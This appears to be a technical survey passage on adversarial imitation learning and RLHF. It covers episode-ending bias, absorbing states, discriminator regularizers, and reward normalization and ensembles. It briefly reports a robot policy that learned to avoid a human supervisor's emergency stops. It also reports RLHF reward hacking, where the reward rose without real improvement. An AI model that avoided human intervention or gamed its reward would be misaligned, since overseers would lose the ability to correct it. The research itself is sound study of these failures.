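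The discriminator trains on these extra records along with all the others, so the absorbing state $s_a$ gets a learned reward $r(s_a)$. If the expert's episodes end early and the agent's do not, this reward is high, and if only the agent's end early, it is low. The return from the last ordinary step becomes

$$R_T=r(s_T,a_T)+\big(\gamma+\gamma^{2}+\gamma^{3}+\dots\big)\,r(s_a)=r(s_T,a_T)+\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,r(s_a)$$

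A constant added to every reward now counts after the episode's end as well as before it. The total it adds is

$$\frac{c\,(1-\gamma^{T})}{1-\gamma}+\frac{\gamma^{T}c}{1-\gamma}=\frac{c}{1-\gamma}$$

which does not depend on $T$, so the agent can no longer collect more of the constant by changing the length of the episode. In the three-state example, suppose that the discriminator cannot tell the two policies apart once they have finished, so that the absorbing state earns 0.693 per step. With the other rewards unchanged, the expert's return is 69.7 and the looping policy's is 69.0. The loop still collects its extra 0.66, but it loses 1.35 by arriving two steps late.

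A program can compute the infinite sum with the closed form on the right of the equation for $R_T$, or it can let the value network learn the sum from the recorded transition from the absorbing state to itself. Kostrikov and colleagues found the closed form much less stable, although it looks easier. They give no reason, but a likely one is that with γ = 0.99 the formula multiplies $r(s_a)$ by 99, so a small change in the discriminator immediately causes a large change in the learning target, while a value network would adjust gradually.

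They tested the remedy on a simulated Kuka robot arm that had to reach a block, or push one block next to another, as fast as possible. People wearing virtual-reality headsets supplied 600 demonstrations. GAIL's positive reward without the absorbing state failed completely, while DAC learned the tasks quickly. This comparison may not isolate the effect of the absorbing state, because the published pseudocode for DAC uses AIRL's reward rather than GAIL's. A cleaner experiment used AIRL's discriminator and the same optimizer throughout, and switched only the learned absorbing reward on or off. Without the learned reward, AIRL ended episodes too early.

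DAC's main result is that it needs about a tenth as much interaction with the environment as GAIL. But DAC also replaced the optimizer with one that reuses old experience, and this change alone could account for much of the reduction, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of how episodes end.

### The winner changes with one switch

Orsini and colleagues provide the best evidence that how episode endings are treated can change the outcome of a comparison. Their program had a setting that turned the absorbing state on or off. Five of their ten tasks had episodes of variable length, and in all five, longer episodes went with better behaviour. In four of these tasks the episode ended early if the simulated robot fell over, and in the fifth it ended if a robot hand dropped the pen it was turning. For each reward formula they reported the 95th percentile of scores over randomly drawn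 settings, which is roughly what a researcher would get by tuning with 13 random trials.

Without the absorbing state, −log(1−D) did much better than the other rewards on these five tasks, but adding the state removed that advantage. AIRL's reward then did best in every environment where the demonstrations came from a trained agent, log D was slightly behind, and −log(1−D) lagged on the humanoid and the pen. A paper comparing GAIL's reward with AIRL's on these robots could therefore have found either one better, depending on a setting it might not have mentioned. Tuning would not have revealed the problem, because these scores already account for tuning.

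Human demonstrations gave a different ranking, with −log(1−D) doing best on two tasks, opening a door and hammering a nail. The people could stop whenever they thought the task was done, but the agent's episodes always lasted 200 steps and some demonstrations were longer, so no policy could have matched the demonstrations' lengths. Orsini and colleagues suspect that −log(1−D) works better when an exact match is impossible because it corresponds to a distance that puts a finite penalty on any mismatch, but two tasks are too few to settle this.

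### When an episode can end well or badly

DAC uses the same absorbing state for every ending. Jena and colleagues argued that this is a problem when an episode can end in either success or failure, because most of the return may come from the absorbing state, however the agent got there. They tested five tasks in small grid worlds. In Empty and DoorKey, only reaching the goal ends the episode. The other three also have wrong endings, such as opening a door of the wrong colour or stepping into lava. They gave each method 1,000 short demonstrations, trained it with PPO on three seeds and recorded 20 episodes per seed. They also included two controls with a constant reward, which learned nothing from the demonstrations. The success rates were:

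| Reward | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1−D) | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Constant, −log 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| log D | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Constant, log 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.65 |
| DAC | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| log D − log(1−D) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.97 |

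Agents trained with GAIL's usual reward almost never completed a task, and their episodes always ran to the time limit, although the same reward did very well on Orsini and colleagues' robots without an absorbing state. Agents trained with the constant penalty solved Empty every time and DistShift about two times in three. A high score on either task is therefore poor evidence that a method has learned from the expert. A high score is much stronger evidence on RedBlueDoors, where the agent must open the red door before the blue one, because agents trained with the constant penalty never succeeded there.

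Jena and colleagues recommend log D − log(1−D), which they call a neutral reward, as a simpler solution than DAC. Their proof assumes an ideal discriminator that always gives $+R$ for the expert's action and $-R$ for any other. Under that assumption, neither looping nor ending early can beat the expert. But a real discriminator gives the agent mostly negative rewards early in training, and its reward for the expert's actions falls to zero when imitation succeeds.

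All five tasks favour an agent that finishes soon, so the experiments cannot rule out the early-ending problem that Kostrikov and colleagues found with this same reward. The neutral reward's lead over log D is also modest given only three seeds. DAC's low scores come from Jena and colleagues' own version, which learns only from current experience, while the original reuses old data. The objection that one absorbing state can hide the difference between success and failure is plausible, but these results are weak evidence of how much it hurts the original DAC.

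### The same fault in newer methods

IQ-Learn, an IRL method from 2021, learns a value function directly and derives the reward from it, without a discriminator. Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues (2023) found in *LS-IQ* that its code nevertheless treated absorbing states as worth zero. They instead give an absorbing state the value $r_A/(1-\gamma)$, where $r_A$ is the highest possible reward if the expert's episode ended and the lowest possible if the learner's did. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between −2 and 2, an absorbing state reached by the learner is worth −200 instead of 0.

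In a test task, a point had to reach the centre of a field without entering a zone that ended the episode. The point reached the centre consistently under the new rule but not under IQ-Learn's. On larger robots, one variant of IQ-Learn did badly on Hopper, Walker and a model of the Atlas humanoid, where episodes often end early, but not on Ant and HalfCheetah, where episodes almost always run their full length. Al-Hafez and colleagues, who ran all the methods in one codebase, suggest that the zero value caused the poor results. The pattern fits that explanation, though the robots also differ in other ways.

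More recently, *RAPID* (Kim, Bae and colleagues, 2025) trained a simulated drone to fly fast between trees, with episodes that ended in a collision or at the goal. Its LS-IQ baseline had the same network and hyperparameters as RAPID and differed only in its rule for absorbing states. The baseline used the value network to estimate the value of an ending, with rewards of +2 and −2. RAPID computed that value in closed form and lowered the +2 to 0, because +2 had rewarded the drone for reaching terminal states even when it was dangerously close to obstacles. In a forest with one tree per 30 square metres and a goal 60 metres away, the drone flew 56 metres on average with RAPID's rule and 20 metres with the baseline's.

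This large difference cannot be attributed to the ending rule alone, because two changes produced it and Kim and colleagues do not report them separately. Al-Hafez and colleagues also used the closed form in their own paper, so the baseline called LS-IQ is not quite the method they described. The finding that the closed form is more stable appears to contradict Kostrikov and colleagues. The results probably differ because $r_A$ in LS-IQ is a fixed number, while $r(s_a)$ in DAC is the output of a network that is still training.

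### Running out of time is a different ending

Some episodes end only because the program stops them. A robot that is still walking after 1,000 steps has not failed, and in the real task it would carry on. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, argued that code should distinguish such a timeout from a true ending. If $\hat v(s')$ is the estimated value of the next state, the learning target should be

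$$y=\begin{cases} r & \text{at a true ending}\\ r+\gamma\,\hat v(s') & \text{otherwise, including at a time limit}\end{cases}$$

If the program uses $r$ alone as the target at a time limit, the target for the same state sometimes includes future reward and sometimes does not, so the value network learns an inaccurate average of the two.

Pardo and colleagues trained PPO on Hopper and Walker in episodes of 300 steps and then tested it in episodes of up to a million steps, where the corrected version significantly outperformed the standard one. Even when trained in 200-step episodes, the corrected agent learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours. The correction is wrong when the deadline is part of the task, so they recommend giving the agent the remaining time as an input in those cases. Their hopper, when given this input, learned to throw itself forward just before time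 ran out.

This choice affects scores even on tasks where every episode has the same length. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) reports significant improvements from the correction on Ant and HalfCheetah, whose agents reach the time limit more often, and says the choice is often overlooked or undocumented. In imitation learning, making this choice incorrectly can reintroduce episode-length bias. DAC adds the absorbing state only after a true ending. Adding it after timeouts too would teach the discriminator that a successful expert regularly enters the same absorbing state as an agent that falls.

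*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) contains a counterpart to the constant-discriminator test, in which a robot policy learns from a human supervisor who can press an emergency stop. When the program treated each stop as a true ending, the policy learned to avoid stops above all else, even though the reward for the correction was always zero, and its success rate at the task collapsed. Treating the stop as a timeout and still counting the value of the next state solved the problem. RLHF raises a related question when a language model reaches its length limit before finishing a response.

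### Is lasting longer part of the task?

A defender of GAIL's usual reward could object that its built-in bias toward survival is not a fault on Hopper. A robot that falls over has failed, the environment's own reward includes a bonus for staying up, and longer episodes went with better behaviour on five of Orsini and colleagues' tasks. If the task requires survival, the higher score reflects a better policy.

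The comparison is supposed to show which method learns more from the expert. The score does reflect a better robot, but the useful information came from the programmer's decision to end the episode at a fall and from the formula that made every reward positive. The same formula failed on the Kuka arm and in the grid worlds. To choose the right sign for the reward, a user would have to know in advance whether the task rewards survival or speed, which is knowledge of the true reward that the method was meant to infer. A survival bonus is legitimate if the paper reports it and every method in the comparison receives it.

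According to the documentation of the *imitation* library, learned absorbing rewards let all algorithms exploit the information in an episode's ending equally, but they do not remove that information. In CartPole an episode ends when a pole falls, and in MountainCar it ends when a car reaches a hilltop. A learner can solve either task by learning only whether the reward for each step is positive or negative. Success on such a task is very weak evidence of how well a method will do on tasks whose endings are less informative.

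The library's developers therefore recommend environments in which every episode has the same length. A companion project called seals provides fixed-length versions of common robot tasks. By default, the library's versions of GAIL, AIRL and preference learning stop with an error if episodes vary in length. Behavioural cloning is exempt because it learns from individual steps and cannot exploit the ending. Christiano and colleagues removed variable-length episodes from their preference experiments in 2017 so that human feedback would be the agent's only guide to the task.

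Fixed-length episodes slow training, because an agent that falls can spend hundreds of steps on the ground. According to the documentation, variable lengths are also acceptable when the ending condition is trivial and the task is hard, as when a robot must solve a Rubik's cube and the episode stops if it falls over. Knowing that falling is bad helps only a little there, though its guidance is that researchers should disclose it.

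Many practical tasks do end on success, and their episodes must keep that ending. Scherer, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards*, fine-tuned a large robot policy on six simulated manipulation tasks. Their learned reward is positive when the robot acts as in the demonstrations, so an implicit reward of zero after the episode ends could encourage the robot to leave a task unfinished. They therefore use the simulator's success flag to trigger an absorbing state. The flag gives the learner information about the true goal that the demonstrations lack. The ordinary reinforcement learning baselines also end their episodes on success, so this information does not favour the learned reward.

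## Which discriminator tricks matter in adversarial imitation?

In adversarial imitation, the discriminator provides every reward until an episode ends. Implementations commonly include a regularizer, which stops the discriminator from separating the expert's data from the policy's too sharply. A paper about a new reward or optimizer seldom presents its regularizer as a contribution, so the regularizer can easily become a confounder.

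### Why an accurate discriminator can give a poor reward

The worry comes from generative adversarial networks (GANs), the image-generation technique that GAIL adapts to imitation. A GAN's generator produces samples, and its discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. The generator improves by following the discriminator's gradient, which points towards changes that make a sample look more real. Arjovsky and Bottou (2017), in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, proved that under the original GAN loss this gradient vanishes as the discriminator approaches perfection. In their experiments, the gradient shrank by about five orders of magnitude within 4,000 discriminator updates.

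An imitation policy receives the discriminator's output as a reward and never uses its gradient, but GAIL's reward can fade in a similar way. Let $\ell=\log D-\log(1-D)$, the raw score that the network produces before converting it to a probability. GAIL's reward −log(1−D) then equals $\log(1+e^{\ell})$. Suppose one action looks more like the expert's than another and scores 2 higher. If the classification is uncertain and the scores are 0 and −2, the rewards are 0.693 and 0.127. If the discriminator classifies both actions as the policy's with near certainty and the scores are −8 and −10, the rewards are 0.0003 and 0.00005. The difference between the rewards is then about 2,000 times smaller. Rescaling the rewards can enlarge it again, but also enlarges the noise. AIRL's reward is $\ell$ itself, so the difference stays at 2, but $\ell$ can grow without limit as the discriminator trains.

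*Lipschitzness Is All You Need To Tame Off-policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Blondé, Strasser and Kalousis, 2020) addresses a different problem, the shape of the reward. A discriminator that has memorized the demonstrations gives a high reward to the demonstrated state-action pairs and a low one to pairs right beside them. The value network reproduces these peaks, and the policy overfits to them. Blondé and colleagues argue that the damage is greatest when the value network learns from its own estimates of later states, as it does in off-policy algorithms such as SAC, which reuse stored experience. Adding up the rewards of a whole episode instead would dilute a single peak.

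The reward can also be unsteady. *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* (2025) tested an adversarial method for imitating recorded movements by stopping updates to the policy while continuing to train the discriminator. The rewards varied widely although the policy's behaviour had not changed. The paper proposes a competing non-adversarial method, so its choice of test is not neutral, but the test is simple and the result fits the theory.

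Keeping the discriminator near chance accuracy is not enough to produce a good agent. *KlaskTron-IL* (2026) describes a GAIL agent for the tabletop ball game Klask, with a rule that froze the discriminator to keep it from getting too far ahead of the agent. The discriminator's accuracy stayed between 55% and 60%, and its loss was about 0.68, close to the 0.693 of pure guessing. Training was stable, but the agent still played badly. The discriminator's score fell steadily as the distance between the player's peg and the ball grew, so it had learned a real feature of expert play, but an agent can stay close to the ball without playing it well.

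### Seven regularizers

A gradient penalty adds a term to the discriminator's loss:

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[(\|\nabla_x D(x)\|-k)^2\big]$$

Here $x$ is a state-action pair, usually sampled at random on the line between an expert pair and a policy pair, and the target slope $k$ is often 1. The penalty pushes the discriminator towards being $k$-Lipschitz near the sampled points, meaning that its outputs never differ by more than $k$ times the distance between its inputs. Blondé and colleagues also tried penalizing only slopes above $k$. This performed about the same, which suggests that the benefit comes from the upper limit on the slope.

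Spectral normalization divides each layer's weight matrix by the most that matrix can stretch any vector. With the usual activation functions, this makes the discriminator's raw score 1-Lipschitz everywhere.

Dropout and weight decay are standard in supervised learning. Dropout switches off a random set of units at each training step, so the network cannot rely on any one feature. Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each update. Mixup trains the discriminator on blends of expert and policy pairs. A blend of 70% expert pair and 30% policy pair gets the label 0.7, so the output has to change gradually between the two. An entropy bonus adds a term to the discriminator's objective that favors outputs near 0.5.

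The positive-unlabelled loss starts from the fact that some of a good policy's behaviour is as good as the expert's, so labelling all of it as fake is a mistake. If a fraction η of the policy's data is expert-like, the program can estimate the loss on the rest by subtraction:

$$\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}[-\log D]+\max\!\big(0,\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[-\log(1-D)]-\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}[-\log(1-D)]\big)$$

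The maximum keeps the estimate from going below zero, which a true loss of this kind cannot do. The user has to choose η.

Some theory supports regularizing. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Benefits of Regularization*, analysed an algorithm with a quadratic penalty on the reward and a KL penalty on the policy. They proved that its error shrinks at least as fast as 1/K + 1/N, where K is the number of practice episodes and N the number of expert trajectories. But their measure of error includes the penalties, and their reward penalty is not one of the seven above, so the theorem does not show which regularizer to use.

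### Half a million agents

In 2021, Orsini and colleagues put all seven into a configurable program with four reinforcement learning algorithms. Five of the tasks involved making a simulated robot walk or run. In the other three, a simulated five-fingered hand had to turn a pen, open a door or hammer a nail. Trained agents supplied a set of demonstrations for each task, and human operators supplied a second set for the door and the hammer, making ten sets in total. Each set had 11 demonstrations, and the program kept one step in twenty from each demonstration.

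Orsini and colleagues drew every setting independently at random, rather than changing one setting at a time from a fixed configuration as an ordinary ablation does, so they tested each value with many combinations of the other settings. Their "wide" experiment varied 57 settings and trained more than 120,000 agents. They then removed the options that were clearly poor and ran a "main" experiment with 43 settings and more than 250,000 agents, and used further runs for follow-up questions. An agent's score was its average return over ten evaluations spread across training, so a method that learned quickly scored higher than one that reached the same level late. They compared options by the 95th percentile of the scores of agents trained with each option.

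Spectral normalization was the best regularizer overall. Dropout and weight decay often matched the gradient penalty, even though only the gradient penalty was designed for adversarial training. On the four easiest tasks (HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker and Ant), agents did very well without regularization, but it mattered on the humanoid and hand tasks. Many earlier papers used only the easier tasks, where a regularizer's success is weak evidence that it is needed.

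The discriminator's best learning rate was between 100 and about 300 times lower than the agent's. Someone who reuses the agent's learning rate for the discriminator, a natural default, could therefore get poor results from a sound method.

Observation normalization often had a much larger effect than the reward formula or the reinforcement learning algorithm. It subtracts a mean from each number in the observation and divides by a standard deviation, so that joint angles and speeds are on similar scales. These statistics can come from the demonstrations and stay fixed, or be updated from the policy's own experience. Normalizing greatly helped or hurt depending on the task, and neither way of computing the statistics was consistently better.

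Fixed normalization statistics could do harm by making the learner too easy to tell apart from the expert. If the expert's torso height has a standard deviation of one centimetre, a learner that crouches 20 centimetres lower is 20 standard deviations away, and the discriminator can identify it from that number alone. Blondé and colleagues found that normalizing the policy's inputs was instrumental to good performance, but that normalizing the discriminator's inputs, with statistics updated during training, mostly hurt. A paper that reports only that observations were normalized therefore omits an important detail, namely whether this applied to the policy, the discriminator or both.

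Several proposed improvements made less difference. Training the policy by behavioural cloning first gave it a good start, but its performance usually dropped quickly because its first updates came from an untrained discriminator and value network. AIRL's shaping term in the discriminator hardly changed the scores. Another AIRL modification, which makes the discriminator's output depend on the current policy's action probabilities, lowered the scores, mainly because it worked badly with SAC. The AIRL paper introduced both modifications to recover rewards that still work when the environment changes, which Orsini and colleagues did not test.

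Later comparisons drew on this work. Arulkumaran and Ogawa Lillrank called GAIL's strong results in their final benchmark unsurprising, given the many improvements to GAIL and the earlier tuning by Orsini and colleagues. Each method got thirty trials, but that budget is equal only in a narrow sense if one method's range of settings comes from a study of half a million agents.

### How a one-factor ablation misleads

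One of the two strong interactions Orsini and colleagues found was between the regularizer and the discriminator's learning rate. Scores rose considerably as the learning rate fell when the discriminator was trained with an entropy bonus, with the positive-unlabelled loss, or without a regularizer. With the other regularizers, scores depended much less on the learning rate. An ablation that added dropout would therefore show a large gain at a high learning rate and a smaller one at a very low rate. Each result would be correct for its own configuration but not for dropout in general. Orsini and colleagues suspect that a very low learning rate itself acts as a regularizer.

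On some tasks, the regularizer's effect also depended on observation normalization. For the gradient penalty, this may be partly because inputs have different scales. Suppose a joint's speed has a standard deviation of 10 and its angle has one of 0.1. With a slope limit of 1 on the raw inputs, the discriminator's output can change by up to 10 over one standard deviation of speed, but by only 0.1 over one of angle. After normalization, it can change by up to 1 over either. The same penalty with the same coefficient is therefore a different constraint in codebases that scale their inputs differently.

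A regularizer can even decide whether a new idea wins. Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025), in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, had a language model search for a better formula to turn the discriminator's score into a reward. The resulting method, DAIL, uses

$$r=\tfrac12\,\sigma(\ell)\,[\tanh(\ell)+1]$$

which always lies between 0 and 1. They ran DAIL and GAIL with five treatments of the discriminator on three simplified Atari games. With 0 for a random policy and 1 for the expert, the average scores were:

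| Regularizer | DAIL | GAIL |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Weight decay | 0.96 | 0.76 |
| Entropy bonus | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Spectral normalization | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.85 | 0.73 |

DAIL beats GAIL under three of the five regularizer settings. GAIL's lead with no regularizer is within the noise, but its lead with the entropy bonus is not. Chirra and colleagues used the gradient penalty as their default, which favours DAIL, though to their credit they printed the whole table. With each method's best regularizer, DAIL leads 0.96 to 0.85. But the researchers searched for DAIL's formula on one of the three games. On the other two, both methods do best with weight decay, and their averages of about 1.04 and 0.98 are too close to tell apart.

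The advice to use spectral normalization also did not hold for GAIL in this table, where it was by far the worst option. Chirra and colleagues took their regularizer settings from Orsini and colleagues, who had chosen them for robots, so the poor result may be due more to the settings than to the technique. *Model Predictive Adversarial Imitation Learning for Planning from Observation* (2025) adopted spectral normalization based on Orsini and colleagues' study. Its appendix cites the study and adds that the technique "appeared to have improved" stability and performance. The paper's real-robot experiment also used a penalty on the size of the weights, which none of its simulated experiments did.

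### Does off-policy imitation need a gradient penalty?

Blondé and colleagues concluded in 2020 that the gradient penalty matters for off-policy GAIL, which they ran on six simulated tasks with up to ten demonstrations and five base seeds. Without the penalty, the agents earned almost no reward. Spectral normalization helped slightly. Adding label smoothing, which replaces the expert's label of 1 with a random number between 0.7 and 1.2, helped considerably but still left the agents far short of the expert. The positive-unlabelled loss did not produce expert-like behaviour on any task. With the gradient penalty, agents came close to the expert. On-policy GAIL learned well without the penalty, and learned faster without it on Ant and HalfCheetah.

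They also offered a mathematical reason. Let δ be the steepest slope of the reward, and let $c$ be the most by which one step of a deterministic environment and policy can magnify a small change in the state and action. With $n$ steps left, the slope of the value function is at most

$$\delta\,\big(1+\gamma c+(\gamma c)^2+\dots+(\gamma c)^{n-1}\big)$$

Over 100 steps, the value function can be about 20 times as steep as the reward if γ*c* is 0.95, and about 2,600 times as steep if it is 1.05. A gradient penalty lowers δ, and the bound falls in proportion. (The bound in the paper is smaller, but its proof assumes that the squared length of a sum of vectors never exceeds the sum of their squared lengths, which is false for two equal vectors.) This is a reason to prefer a smooth reward, but an upper limit on the slope cannot prove that learning fails without the penalty.

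The experiments by Orsini and colleagues contradict the strong form of the claim. Their best agents were mostly off-policy too, and on four of the same robots they needed no explicit regularizer. The regularizer's interaction with the learning rate most likely explains the difference. Blondé and colleagues compared their variants in one base configuration, while Orsini and colleagues varied the discriminator's learning rate and input normalization along with the regularizer. Blondé and colleagues limited their conclusion to their own computational setting, runs of 12 or 48 hours on 16 parallel workers, but their paper's title doesn't include that limit.

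A later version of the paper replies that the two studies complement each other. It argues that dropout, weight decay and mixup all tend to make a network smoother, so their success supports the view that smoothness matters most. This is a reasonable account of why those regularizers work, but it doesn't explain the good results with no regularizer unless a low learning rate also keeps the discriminator smooth. That may well be true, and researchers could check it by measuring the discriminator's slope in successful runs without a regularizer. But the claim would then be that the reward must be smooth, by whatever means. Later evidence does not support reading the 2020 result more narrowly, as an instruction to add a gradient penalty.

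### Which change made Discriminator-Actor-Critic faster?

*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (DAC) is the best-known case of several changes arriving together. Kostrikov and colleagues compared it with the original GAIL code, which uses TRPO. DAC replaced TRPO with TD3, an off-policy algorithm similar to SAC, and trained the discriminator on stored experience as well. It also added a gradient penalty and the learned reward for absorbing states. Only the last of these changes got an experiment of its own:

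| Change from GAIL | Tested separately in the DAC paper? | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| TD3 with stored experience | No | Orsini and colleagues: PPO needs far more interaction than any of three off-policy algorithms |
| Discriminator trained on stored experience | No | Orsini and colleagues: the larger the store, the better |
| Gradient penalty | No | Blondé and colleagues: essential in a similar system. Orsini and colleagues: unnecessary on the four easiest tasks |
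| Learned absorbing reward | Yes | Orsini and colleagues: crucial where episodes vary in length |

Most of the tenfold reduction in environment interaction probably comes from the change of optimizer. Orsini and colleagues randomly sampled regularizer and absorbing-state settings for every optimizer, so differences in these settings do not explain why their off-policy algorithms outperformed PPO. Results in the DAC paper also suggest that the optimizer can have a large effect. Replacing TRPO with PPO, with no other changes from DAC, reduced the number of steps GAIL needed on one task from about 25 million to about 10 million.

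The gradient penalty's contribution is harder to isolate. Kostrikov and colleagues added it because a discriminator overfits easily when it trains on stored experience. If TD3 would have failed without the penalty at their learning rate, then the gain in sample efficiency depends on both, and the credit can't be meaningfully divided between them. Running DAC with and without the penalty at several learning rates would have settled this. The evidence is strongest for the learned absorbing reward, but for a different benefit, the removal of episode-length bias.

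### Demonstrations from people and from trained agents

In the experiments by Orsini and colleagues, human demonstrations changed which discriminator worked best as well as which reward. The number of hidden units generally mattered little unless it was very small, but with human data, a network with fewer units did significantly better. On the door task with human data, a discriminator given only states worked better than one also given actions. Both results would make sense if a discriminator with more capacity or more information picks up on the operators' individual habits, which are irrelevant to the task.

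Orsini et al. conclude that artificial demonstrations are not a good proxy for human ones. The warning is sensible, but the evidence comes from two tasks with the same simulated hand. The human recordings also differ in length from the agent's episodes, which confounds the comparison. Researchers could remove this confounder by recording people under the agent's time limit, or by giving the trained demonstrators episodes that vary in length as much as the human ones. Blondé et al. and Chirra et al. both took their demonstrations from PPO agents, so their rankings of regularizers have not yet been tested on human data.

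## What do reward normalization and reward-model ensembles add?

Preference-learning programs usually normalize the reward model's scores, and some average the scores of several reward models. Both choices can change the reward's scale, which determines how strongly the KL penalty restrains the policy.

### Doubling the reward is the same as halving β

As in the derivation of DPO, the best policy under a KL penalty is the reference policy reweighted by $\exp(r/\beta)$. The reward and β enter only through their ratio, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. Suppose a prompt has two possible answers. The reference policy gives the better one 20% of the time, the reward model scores it 1 point higher, and β is 0.5. The odds of the better answer rise from 0.25 to 0.25 × e² ≈ 1.85, which is a probability of 65%. The second row doubles the reward gap, and the third halves β instead:

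| Reward gap | β | Probability of the better answer | KL from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 65% | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 93% | 1.27 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 93% | 1.27 |

A paper that runs two reward models at the same β may be comparing two strengths of penalty if the models' scores differ in spread. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) points out that this happens when researchers correct a reward model for a known bias, because the correction also changes the spread of its scores. It recommends reporting that spread during training.

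DPO has the same ambiguity even though it has no separate reward model. According to *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026), DPO's β is the KL coefficient divided by the scale of the noise in people's choices. The same β can therefore correspond to a different KL penalty on a dataset whose labellers were less consistent.

The equivalence applies to perfect optimization, which real training does not reach. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz et al., 2026) estimated the highest reward possible at each KL divergence and found that PPO and DPO fell well short of it on both tasks tested. Training procedures with the same theoretical optimum can also give different results. Some programs occasionally reset the reference policy to the current policy, and *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning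 from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that *k* rounds of this should have the same result as dividing β by *k*. In its experiments, the learned reward behaved as predicted, but resetting the reference policy gave a significantly higher true reward than lowering β.

Adjusting β during training can also cancel a change in reward scale. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) notes that many programs do this to keep the KL near a target. If the rewards double, β settles at twice its former value and the best policy stays the same. Whether reward scale is a confounder therefore depends on whether β is adjusted, which a paper may not mention.

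### What to normalize, and with which statistics

The simplest normalization method subtracts a mean from every score and divides by a standard deviation *s*, both computed once on a dataset. When each response gets a single score, subtracting a constant leaves the best policy unchanged. Dividing by *s* is equivalent to multiplying β by *s*.

The overall standard deviation of rewards can be misleading, because reward models learn only to compare responses to the same prompt. In *Investigating on RLHF methodology*, Kutalev and Markoff (2024) give an example in which an excellent answer to one prompt scores 1 and a mediocre answer to another scores 100. If average scores vary between prompts with a standard deviation of 10, and answers to the same prompt vary with a standard deviation of 1, the overall standard deviation is about 10. Dividing by it makes the differences between answers to the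 same prompt about ten times smaller.

A second method keeps running statistics as training proceeds and often clips the result:

$$\tilde r=\mathrm{clip}\Big(\frac{r-\text{mean}}{\text{standard deviation}},\,-\delta,\,\delta\Big)$$

Clipping does more than rescale, since the policy gains nothing by pushing a score beyond δ.

Per-batch whitening normalizes rewards using the current batch's mean and standard deviation, so the effective β can change at every step. If the policy's responses start to receive similar scores, the standard deviation falls, and dividing by it magnifies the remaining differences. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a successor to PPO that compares several responses to each prompt, normalizes within each prompt's group. This removes the differences between prompts, but a trivial difference in scores on one prompt can then count as much as a large one on another.

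Advantage normalization happens later than reward normalization. It rescales the advantage, which is how much better an action turned out than the value network expected, within each batch. In most RLHF code the reward already includes the KL penalty by then, so rescaling changes the size of the update but not the balance between reward and penalty. Normalizing the reward before adding the penalty does change that balance. If a paper mentions only "normalization", readers can't tell which of the two it means.

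In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023) compared several of these methods on a 7-billion-parameter language model. With a basic version of PPO, the reward rose while human and GPT-4 judges saw no matching improvement, and the responses became longer and more formulaic. Dividing rewards by a running standard deviation made no visible difference, although Engstrom and colleagues had found reward scaling important on simulated robots. Normalizing and clipping the reward did make training more stable. Tightly clipping the normalized advantages had a similar effect but was harder to tune, so Zheng and colleagues recommended normalizing and clipping the reward instead. Their final method, PPO-max, normalizes and clips rewards with running statistics and then adds the KL penalty.

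Kutalev and Markoff recommended the opposite, based on models of 7 and 29 billion parameters. When they normalized scores with a moving average and standard deviation, training often diverged suddenly. Normalizing advantages in each batch worked much better. But after the scores stopped improving late in training, the updates stayed as large as before and became chaotic, and the model slowly got worse. They had to stop early or lower the learning rate.

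Neither study settles which method is better. Zheng and colleagues relied mostly on training curves from runs they stopped early, and Kutalev and Markoff describe their failed runs only briefly. PPO-max also clips rewards and pretrains the value network, which may be why running statistics worked there. But both teams had versions of PPO that failed, and any of those would have been an easy baseline to beat.

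Reward scale also makes it hard to compare advice about the KL penalty weight, β. Zheng and colleagues found the penalty critical at a weight of 0.05 and contrasted this with work at Anthropic, which used 0.001 and saw little effect. A reader cannot tell how much the two penalties differed relative to the rewards without knowing the spread of rewards in both programs.

### How several reward models become one score

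An ensemble combines the scores of several reward models, which helps only if the models differ. Christiano and colleagues trained each model on a different random sample of the comparisons. Other researchers use the same data for every model but vary the seed, which changes the initial weights of the output layer and the order of the examples. *UMM-RM* (2025) lists designs that need less compute, such as one shared network with several output layers.

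The program should put the members on a common scale before averaging, because one whose scores have ten times the spread of the others would nearly decide the average alone. What happens next depends on the rule for combining them. The mean treats all members equally, the minimum takes the most pessimistic score, and a variance-penalized score is $\bar r-w\,\mathrm{Var}(r)$, where $\bar r$ is the mean and $w$ sets the price of disagreement. Here is an invented example with three members and $w=0.5$:

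| | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Mean | Minimum | Variance-penalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.8 | 0.99 |
| Answer B | 3.0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1.30 | 0.3 | 0.57 |

Member 1 greatly overrates answer B. The mean still ranks B above A, but by 0.3 points rather than member 1's 2 points, while the other two rules rank A higher. The penalty weight $w$ also depends on the scale of the scores. Doubling every score doubles the mean but quadruples the variance, so B's penalized score would fall to −0.32.

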